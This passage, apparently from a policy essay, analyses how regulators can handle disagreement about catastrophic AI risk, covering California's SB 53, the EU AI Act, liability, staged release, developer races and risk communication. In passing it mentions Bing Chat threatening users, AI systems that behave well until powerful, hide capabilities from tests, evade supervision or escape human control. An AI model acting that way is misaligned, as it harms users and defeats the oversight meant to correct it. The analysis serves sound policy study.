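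The developer in the running example could therefore report its 0.1% estimate and release the system without the safeguard. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a developer that is honestly optimistic faces little risk of a penalty. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state can sue for these penalties, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

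The public can't easily check the developer's estimate. Incident reports and assessments of models that developers use internally are exempt from California's public records law, although the state must publish anonymized yearly summaries of incidents from 2027. Officials must review each year which models and developers the AI law should cover. They must consider input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, but the law doesn't mention the general public.

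California is moving towards using outside experts. Two laws Newsom signed in September 2026 create standards for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The November recommendations suggest that the state could choose the auditor for each evaluation, rather than the company. Rif Saurous, who works for the AI evaluator METR, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

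The European Union's AI Act also starts from the developer's assessment. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that a very capable model does widespread harm, such as to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

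Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront human extinction. The Act doesn't use the word "extinction", but its preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control. Developers who sign the code propose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if it has doubts, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangers.

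### Should rules wait for evidence?

Newsom's veto was part of a wider dispute about how much evidence governments need before they adopt binding rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want a high standard. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until researchers understood what dangers AI adds to those of existing computer systems. A group of 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies.

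Waiting makes most sense when a rule would cause large losses and be hard to reverse. If the regulator in the running example is right, a ban loses 0.5 for each release it stops. Legislatures are also often slow to repeal bad laws.

Casper and colleagues reply that such a high standard can delay the evidence. Developers hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents could be used against the companies in court.

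Evidence about rare disasters may also come too late. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. That is a reason to check the 17 researchers' argument carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. People can also ask for evidence without opposing regulation. Alondra Nelson, another of the 17, was later one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations.

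Casper and colleagues' reply is most useful for distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Of 15 such measures, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025, while the US federal government had only one, a national AI safety institute.

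The running example supports this. Suppose the regulator reached its 1% by giving the developer's estimate a 10 in 11 chance of being right and the public's 10% estimate a 1 in 11 chance. If a test could reveal which estimate was right, the regulator could block the release if it was the public's, which would raise the expected value from 0.5 to 0.86. The regulator should therefore be willing to require a test that costs up to 0.36, even though it rejected a safeguard that costs 0.3. Even a test that recognised a dangerous system only half the time would be worth 0.18.

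Critics might object that process rules burden companies and lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues think the burden is usually light, and that if the information these rules produce persuades politicians to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. But the two kinds of rule can overlap, since a compulsory six-month audit is also a six-month ban. Process rules also protect people only if a dangerous system gives some warning. The reports would show no problem if the system behaved well in every test and its first visible failure was the catastrophe.

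## Rules for developers who disagree with the regulator about the danger

Economists' standard remedy for harm to third parties is to make whoever causes it pay for it. The regulator then doesn't have to judge each release, because the developer has its own reason to weigh the harm. But a developer that thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely expects to pay almost nothing, so the rule barely affects its decisions.

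### Why liability feels cheap to an optimist

Suppose the developer in the running example must pay the whole loss of 50 if a catastrophe happens. It puts the risk at 0.1%, so it expects to pay 0.05. The regulator puts the risk at 1%, so it expects harm of 0.5. If the safeguard cost 0.2 instead of 0.3, the regulator would want it, because it is worth 0.25 at a risk of 1%. The developer would leave it out, because it would expect to save only 0.025 in damages.

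A larger penalty could close the gap, but the right size depends on what the developer believes.

| Developer's estimate | Expected cost of paying for a loss of 50 | Penalty that would feel like 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 500 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |

The developer in the example needs a penalty of 500, ten times the actual harm. A developer who agreed with the regulator would expect the same penalty to cost it 5, which would stop it from making a release that the regulator values at 0.5. Asking developers what they believe doesn't help, because each has a reason to exaggerate its fears. A developer that claimed to put the risk at 10% would get a penalty of 5, which would have an expected cost of only 0.005 at its real estimate.

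No company could pay 500 if a release that earns it at most 1 causes a catastrophe. A developer that would go bankrupt after paying 1 expects to pay only 0.1, even if it shares the public's 10% estimate of the risk, so it goes ahead with the release.

### A model with hidden beliefs

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out what a regulator should do instead. In their model, one developer can sell an AI system to identical households over two periods, the short run and the long run. The system may cause internal harm, which affects the user (for example, it may manipulate them into bad choices), and external harm, which affects everyone and grows with the number of users. Nobody knows how large either harm is. The developer is more optimistic than society about both. The regulator shares society's view but can't observe the developer's.

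Users who expect a system to manipulate them will pay less for it, so the developer has a reason to care about internal harm. External harm doesn't affect the price, because a household suffers it whether or not it buys. Let v be what the system is worth to a user after internal harm, and let h be the external harm that one user's use does to each household. The developer releases the system if

v ≥ χ × h, using the developer's estimate of h

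whereas society wants a release only if

v ≥ (N + χ) × h, using society's estimate of h

Here χ is 1 if the developer suffers the external harm as a household does, and 0 otherwise. From society's point of view, the developer therefore errs both by ignoring the harm to all N households and by underestimating h.

A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs corrects only the neglect of other people. With such a tax, the developer's expected payoff from a release equals the social value plus

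(N + χ) × (society's estimate of h − developer's estimate of h) × number of users

If everyone agrees about h, this extra term is zero and the developer makes the right decision. In the running example, the term is 50 × (1% − 0.1%) = 0.45, the difference between the developer's value for the release (0.95) and the regulator's (0.5). The developer would also release a less useful system with a benefit of 0.3, because it values that release at 0.25, even though the regulator values it at −0.2.

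The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for its own estimate of the expected harm. A fee of 0.5 before release costs an optimist as much as a pessimist. Compulsory insurance would work similarly, since an insurer that put the risk at 1% would charge about 0.5 whatever its client believed. But Guerreiro and colleagues point out that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies.

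An advance fee is enough to regulate a single release decision if the developer suffers none of the harm. The fee fails when the developer also decides how widely to test the system. In the model, the developer tests the system by selling it to a limited group, which may reveal how harmful it is. A larger group makes this more likely.

Suppose the regulator gives the public's 10% a one in three chance of being right and the developer's 0.1% a two in three chance. Its average estimate is then 3.4%, and a full release is worth −0.7 in the first period. If a trial reveals that the developer was right, a full release in the second period is worth 0.95. If it reveals that the public was right, the regulator withdraws the system. Suppose also that the chance of getting an answer is the square root of the share of users in the trial, so that testing on 25% of users gives a 50% chance. With equal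 weight on the two periods, the regulator wants the share m that maximises

−0.7m + 0.633√m

where 0.633 is two thirds of 0.95. The best trial covers about 20% of users. It is worth 0.14, compared with 0 for a ban and −0.07 for releasing the system to everyone and withdrawing it later if it proves dangerous.

If the developer chooses how many users to test on and pays a fee equal to the expected harm at the regulator's estimate, it loses 0.7 from a full release in the first period, just as society does. But it is sure that the trial will prove it right, so it uses 0.95 where the regulator uses 0.633, and tests on 46% of users. To correct this, the fee would have to depend on what the developer expects the trial to show, which would give developers another reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single fee for all developers can at best balance the mistakes of the more optimistic ones against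 those of the less optimistic ones.

### Release in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users directly. The regulator allows a full release if, by its own estimate, the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Otherwise, it caps the release at the most useful size for a trial, which is 20% of users in the example. After the trial, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

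The cap works because every developer in the model wants a larger trial than the regulator does. A developer who puts the danger at 0.1% and one who puts it at 0.5% both sell to as many people as the cap allows, so the regulator doesn't need to know what either believes. The cap achieves the best possible result by the regulator's own beliefs. A tax could do the same by confiscating all revenue from a developer who sold to any number of users other than the cap, but it would then effectively be a cap.

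The rule still works if the developer can't pay large damages. It also works if users overlook the harm a system does to them. In that case, the developer can charge full price for a manipulative product, and the gap between its interests and society's is even wider.

The 2023 version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), found regulatory approval insufficient by itself and recommended compulsory testing combined with liability. The 2026 version replaces liability with approval after the trial. That makes sense when developers disagree with the regulator, because a developer who doesn't expect to cause harm has little reason to fear paying for it.

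Staged release is already common in finance. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes", in which companies test new products on a limited number of customers, since Britain introduced the idea in 2015. In April 2026, Anthropic chose to release its Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group so that it could learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues consider the European Union's approach to AI closer to their rule and the American approach closer to liability, which suits cases where developers know much more than the regulator and mostly agree with it.

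Under this rule, the regulator doesn't need to know the developer's estimate, but it still has to choose between its own estimate and the public's. In the running example, a regulator that kept its own estimate of 1% would value a full release at 0.5, so it would skip the trial and allow the release.

### Wait, try it out or set a limit?

Other economists have reached different conclusions about how fast to proceed, mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

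Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence about the danger comes with time. A new technology raises growth but may lead to a disaster, and some industries can't stop using the technology after one happens. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever happen and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) until one does.

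In the numerical example, μ, the estimated probability that the technology leads to disaster, starts at 20%, and the disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly because its greater capabilities would also do more damage in a disaster.

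Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes can achieve the best result if the government sets a separate rate for each industry. This doesn't contradict Guerreiro and colleagues, because everyone in Acemoglu and Lensman's model agrees about the probability of disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mostly to keep the model simple, that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

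*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces this assumption with learning by doing. In the model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so no one learns about the harm by waiting to adopt it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar view in 2025 when he said that the way to deal with AI's risks was to "ship product and learn".

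If society can reverse its decision, Gans finds that it should adopt fully whenever

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

where b is the benefit per period, d is the harm per period if the technology is harmful, μ is the probability that it is, and δ is the weight on the second period. With a benefit of 1, a harm of 50 and equal weight on both periods, this holds up to a μ of about 4%. That is twice the 2% at which a release stops being worthwhile for its own sake, because an early loss buys useful knowledge.

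If nobody can reverse the decision, early adopters are stuck with any harm they discover. With the same numbers, society should then adopt fully only if μ is below about 1%. At 2%, it should start with half, and above about 2.4% it shouldn't start at all.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who also doesn't know what the developer will privately learn while developing the technology, or how quickly. They look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the developer might learn.

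The answer is a fixed fee followed by a hard limit on development, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so the rule doesn't distort its response to bad news. The developer always wants to go further than the regulator wants it to, so if it decides to stop early, the regulator would want it to stop too. It must stop at the limit no matter how good the news is.

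The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". A developer that keeps the whole benefit of 1 but bears only 5 of the 50 in harm wants to continue at any risk below 20%, while the regulator wants to stop above 2%. If years without an accident lower the developer's estimate from 25% to 15%, it will want to go ahead, though 15% is still far too high for the regulator. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, the damage from this kind of optimism has no upper bound.

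If the regulator also learns more about the danger, it should raise or lower the limit as its own estimate changes, but not merely because the developer has become more confident. It therefore needs experts who can judge the evidence without relying on the developer.

| | Source of evidence | Can society undo a mistake? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Passing time | Only in some industries | Adopt slowly, then faster |
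| Gans | Use of the technology | Depends on the case | Adopt to learn if reversible, otherwise start small or wait |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A trial with public results | Yes, by withdrawing the system | Cap the trial, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Development, observed first by the developer | No | Set a hard limit and move it as the regulator learns |

### What a small trial can miss

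In the models where society learns from using AI, society survives any harm it discovers and can respond to it. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but much less so for catastrophic AI risk.

One problem is that catastrophes may be rare even in dangerous systems. Suppose the catastrophe itself is the only sign of danger. A regulator that initially gave the public's estimate a 33% chance of being right would still give it a 31% chance after one safe trial on all users. The regulator should approve the system only once that chance falls below about 19%, which would take eight safe trials. If the public were right, the chance of a catastrophe during those eight trials would be 57%.

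A trial is much more useful if dangerous systems usually give some warning, for example by trying to evade supervision. With the same starting estimate of 33%, a trial that produces no warnings justifies approval only if it would expose at least 53% of dangerous systems. Nobody knows whether current tests would expose that many.

The size of the trial may not limit the harm either. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that external harm is proportional to the number of users, so a trial on 20% of them does 20% of the damage. But a single copy of an AI system that escapes human control might be enough to cause all of it. If the trial in the example carried the full 3.4% risk, it would bring a benefit of 0.2 and an expected harm of 1.7. Even a trial certain to reveal the truth would improve the later decision by only 0.63, so a ban would be better.

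When harm is delayed, trials would nearly always understate it. In the model, the harm people see in the short run may be higher or lower than the long-run harm, but the two match on average. That doesn't hold for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise, or for damage that takes decades to appear.

Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider a release that nobody can reverse. With no second stage, the regulator allows the release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. In the running example, this brings back the original dispute between the public's estimate of 10% and the regulator's estimate of 1%.

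Staged release is therefore best suited to dangers that show early signs and grow with use. For other dangers, the regulator has to rely on evidence gathered before anyone outside the company uses the system. Gans calls this "lab learning" and warns that it may miss effects that depend on how people respond to a product in real life.

A trial may also reveal nothing about the danger. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator's estimate then does not change, so a system too risky to release before the trial is still too risky afterwards.

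### Developers who fear the danger and build anyway

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society, but some people at AI companies are, including Hubinger at Anthropic. Even a developer who shares the public's estimate of 10% may need regulation, because competition can make that developer release a dangerous system.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy it pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe. If it isn't, both developers suffer a loss D. With a probability of disaster p and nothing for the loser of the race, their expected payoffs are

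first to deploy: (1 − p)V − pD − I

second: −pD

The expected loss pD is the same whether a developer goes first or second, so it doesn't affect the developer's choice. Suppose p is 10%, D is 50, V is 1 and I is 0.3. A developer expects to lose 4.4 if it deploys and 5 if its rival does, so it deploys. If the disaster were twice as bad, the developer would expect to lose 9.4 if it deployed and 10 if its rival did, so it would still deploy.

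With these numbers, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 5.9, but a developer will race for any prize above 0.33. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment without weakening the incentive to go first.

The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival might not, a developer who waits might avoid the disaster altogether. In the example, deploying first is better only if the rival is at least 88% likely to go ahead. If the disaster is twice as bad, the figure rises to 94%, so greater danger does discourage deployment when the rival might wait. Tan argues that even a smaller AI disaster wouldn't stop the race, because the prize would still go to the winner. But such a disaster might slow the race if each developer came to believe the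 other would hesitate.

Pessimism can even be a reason to race. A developer who puts the risk from its own system at 10% and from its rival's at 12% expects to lose 6 by coming second, so going first now leaves it better off by 1.6 instead of 0.6. Tan calls the difference the "saviour premium". This premium grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers who fear AI most may be the most determined to build it first. He sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

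In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies also divide their resources between speed and safety, and they too race at an expected loss if the market is large enough. Wioletta Dziuda gives the reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work: "Because other firms are racing". A company that stays out of the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

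More competitors make this race more dangerous, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Limiting those resources, for example by restricting computing power, always delays AGI, but whether it also reduces the danger depends on the size of the market. Reducing the number of companies can help, as can starting a cautious public project, which may lead private developers to slow down too.

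### Choosing a rule for a race

Liability deters frightened developers more than confident ones. Unlike the shared loss, it falls only on the developer who deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. In Tan's race with the numbers above, going first is worth an extra 0.6, and a penalty above 6 deters a developer who puts the risk at 10%. Deterring a developer who puts it at 0.1% would take a penalty of about 700.

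Tan recommends a liability of 2D, the total harm to both developers, which would be 100 here. He accepts that nobody could enforce it after an extinction, but argues that it would still deter developers because they can't tell whether a failure would be survivable. This argument holds only to the extent that survivable disasters make up a large part of the risk and the developer could pay for them.

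Sharing the prize would give developers less reason to deploy first. In the example without a saviour premium, the advantage of deploying first disappears if the loser receives a third of the prize. But sharing wouldn't stop a developer who thinks its rival is more dangerous. With a saviour premium of 1, that developer would deploy first even if the two split the prize equally.

A limit that binds every developer is more reliable, because it also removes the fear of what a rival will do. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the UChicago Harris article that this may be why some companies ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A limit on only one developer could make things worse by letting a less careful rival win the race, and a national regulator may be able to impose only this kind of limit when some competitors are foreign.

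The two-stage rule is also weak here, because its cap depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the regulator puts the risk at 1% and two competing developers put it at 10%, the regulator allows a full release and both developers race towards an outcome they fear. The regulator should treat the developers' fear as evidence of danger, because admitting to a danger usually hurts a company's business.

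But an established company might exaggerate the danger to keep new competitors out. The regulator could test for this by offering a limit that also applies to the company. A company that truly believes the risk is 10% expects to lose at least 4.4 in the race, so it should welcome the limit. One that privately puts the risk at 0.1% would give up the chance to win about 0.65, and would probably ask for an exemption.

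## Correcting beliefs with evidence and information

A hard limit can restrain developers without changing their minds, but a regulator could also try to narrow the disagreement by giving people better information. To correct a belief about a danger, the regulator needs a better-grounded estimate than the one people already have, a message they understand and a source they trust. American officials came close to having all three for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground.

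### Why radon was easier

Scientists know how dangerous radon is because they spent decades following uranium miners, who breathed a lot of it. Anyone can measure it at home with a cheap kit. The US Environmental Protection Agency advises people to fix their homes if the reading reaches 4 picocuries per litre of air. It estimates that a lifetime at that level would cause lung cancer in about 7 in 1,000 people who have never smoked and 62 in 1,000 smokers.

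In the late 1980s, the economist V. Kerry Smith and his colleagues studied about 2,300 homeowners in New York State. Each household learned its own radon reading and received one of several leaflets. The leaflets varied in whether they explained the risk in numbers or words and whether they instructed or coaxed readers, and one was a single page. Homeowners adjusted their beliefs about their risk in response to their readings, and they generally learned more from the fuller booklets than from the single page. The public tended to worry less about radon than experts did, so informing people well often meant making them more afraid.

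AI has no equivalent of the miners or the kit. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with medicines. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to patients, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Homeowners also had a reason to study the leaflet because they could fix their own houses, but members of the public can't fix an AI system themselves.

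### What happens when people hear the warnings

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the probability that audience members gave, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies could carry on largely unimpeded.

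Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| How much people had heard about the subject | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
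|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they ought to sound more worried after the talk. There was no comparison group, and nobody asked the audience again a month later.

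It is also unclear whether the event corrected anyone. Beforehand, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates, and newcomers had gained the most confidence. If the experts were the better judges, the event moved newcomers away from them. The survey also couldn't have detected the disagreement in the running example, because its lowest range, "under 5%", includes the regulator's 1%, the developer's 0.1% and the 2% at which release stops being worthwhile.

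*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which randomly assigned 815 Americans to different reading material. One group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and the equivalent ratio for faith in safety testing was about 37.

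The results for loss of control, the topic closest to catastrophe, were inconclusive. The results compare the same readers before and after reading, so random assignment doesn't rule out that some gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the fall in trust is awkward for a regulator that hopes to calm people with test results, because the warnings may make those results less convincing.

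The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, either in language that made it sound human ("how they think and make the decisions they do") or in drier terms. The wording made almost no difference to their views. Regulators therefore probably can't do much to reduce public fear, at least in the short run, by asking journalists not to describe AI as if it were alive.

How a question expresses probability may matter far more. A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers. Other readers suspected that the example odds shown with the question had lowered the answers. If the public's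 10% in the running example shrank that much, it would become 1 in 10 million, far below even the developer's estimate. A regulator should find out whether people really hold such a belief before trying to correct it.

### Why months of argument changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who think hard about catastrophe can persuade each other. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers to humanity. Participants made forecasts, explained them and argued in teams, and could earn money for persuasive explanations. The tournament produced the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.

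Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. They add that confirming evidence is easier to find when a forecast is so distant that nobody will be embarrassed by it. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, though this pattern also fits a sincere belief that the danger is some way off.

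The format probably didn't help. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled that notes were hastily written and that replies could take more than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the question. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The institute then tried a more intensive format, bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

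Even that fall was partly a response to news rather than argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each side could describe the other's case, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Neither starting point is a factual claim that can be looked up.

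The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an outside evaluator would find AI systems able to survive and copy themselves without human help. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A regulator that waited for the answer would therefore still face nearly all of the disagreement.

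Some of the dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics were also worried even by their own low estimates, and one thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. That is wrong in the running example, where the harm is 50, but it would be right if the harm were above 140, because a 1% risk would then be too high to allow the release even with the safeguard.

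Argument seems to work better when there are facts to check. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) follows up on an experiment in which a chatbot used evidence to answer people's particular reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The follow-up found that this also works when people think they are talking to a human. But a chatbot can find much less evidence about a possible future catastrophe than about a conspiracy that supposedly already happened.

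Scientists who work with their opponents can produce new evidence, but even their own experiments often don't clearly change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked this way said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Does anyone have a better estimate?

The tournament's results so far give a regulator little basis for trusting superforecasters over experts, or the reverse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that events had settled by 2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change.

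Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Across the whole tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk. The more pessimistic group's accuracy about how fast AI would improve therefore doesn't show that it was right about extinction. But the calmer group was badly wrong about one of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the lower estimate is the more reasonable one.

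The regulator in the running example can therefore correct particular claims, such as those about what a system can do or whether an incident happened, but it lacks the measurement it would first need to justify telling the public that the answer is 1%.

### Writing the disaster first and estimating it afterwards

Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for getting better estimates that they call dark speculation. They take the idea from American terrorism insurance. The US government has sent insurers a story about a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specifying even the street corner and the wind speed, and asked them what the attack would cost. Nothing like it has ever happened, but insurers can estimate the damage because the story is so specific.

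For AI, one team would write a story about a catastrophe and pass it to separate insurance specialists. Carpenter and colleagues describe one in which a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The specialists would estimate how often such an event might happen and how much harm it would do. An agency would combine these figures with earlier ones, publish the story and the new total, and start again with another story.

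The expected yearly loss from an imagined catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is how often it happens per year and ξ is the average loss when it does. An analyst who considers only past disasters has a probability π of thinking of this one anyway, and so underestimates the yearly loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. If the specialists expect an attack once in 1,000 years and a loss of $20 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of the attack would underestimate it by $14 million a year on average.

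The opposite mistake is to overestimate a catastrophe so badly that the regulator bans or delays a technology it should have allowed. In the model, speculation makes this mistake more likely if the analysts who estimate the risk are as frightened as the writers who speculate about it, since analysts who had never heard the writers' stories would not have overreacted to them. A false alarm is also more likely to lead to a ban early in the process, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

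In the running example, the regulator blocks a release when the expected loss is above 1. Suppose every round of estimates so far has given 0.5, which corresponds to the regulator's 1%, and a new round wrongly gives 5, which corresponds to the public's 10%. If that is the second round, the average jumps to 2.75 and the regulator blocks the release. If it is the tenth, the average is only 0.95 and the release goes ahead. However, the release would also go ahead if the tenth round's estimate were correct.

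Carpenter and colleagues would keep the specialists separate from the writers mainly so that sceptical specialists can give a terrifying story a very low probability. They simply assume, however, that specialists become more sceptical as the imagined disaster gets bigger, and that closer analysis would put the chance of the exaggerated event near zero. People disagree about whether that is true of AI catastrophe, and the specialists never find out whether their estimates were right.

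The method might do more for safety than for the estimates, because a detailed story shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. In the subway story, an alert that someone had asked an AI system for cheap poisons could lead the police to check laboratories. The drawback for correcting public beliefs is that the agency would regularly publish vivid examples, which make disasters seem more likely. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, but their reason is that a hostile AI system might read them and choose a different plan.

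### Evidence that governments can produce

Governments can also collect evidence about real systems. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and California will soon have its yearly incident summaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 countries, is easier to trust because no single company or government controls it. But it gives no probability of catastrophe, so readers can't use it to judge whether an estimate of 10% is too high.

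Test results go out of date quickly. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. This result was reassuring about the models of the time, but it is weak evidence about today's. Tests can also miss dangers, because testers look only for those they have thought of and a system may hide what it can do.

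Incident reports can also make incidents appear to rise when they are falling. Suppose companies report 10% of 100 incidents one year. The next year, a new law raises the reporting rate to 50%, but only 40 incidents occur. The published total doubles from 10 to 20, although the real number has fallen by more than half. A regulator should explain this possibility before it publishes the first figures, because a later explanation will sound like an excuse.

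Evidence can raise fear even when it is reported honestly and interpreted correctly. The regulator in the earlier example reached its 1% estimate by giving the developer a 10 in 11 chance of being right and the public a 1 in 11 chance. Suppose it now runs a test that has a 50% chance of finding a problem if the public is right and no chance if the developer is right. There is about a 95% chance that the test finds nothing, which lowers the regulator's estimate to 0.57%, and about a 5% chance that it finds a problem, which raises the estimate to 10%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average 1%, because otherwise the regulator should have changed its estimate before running the test.

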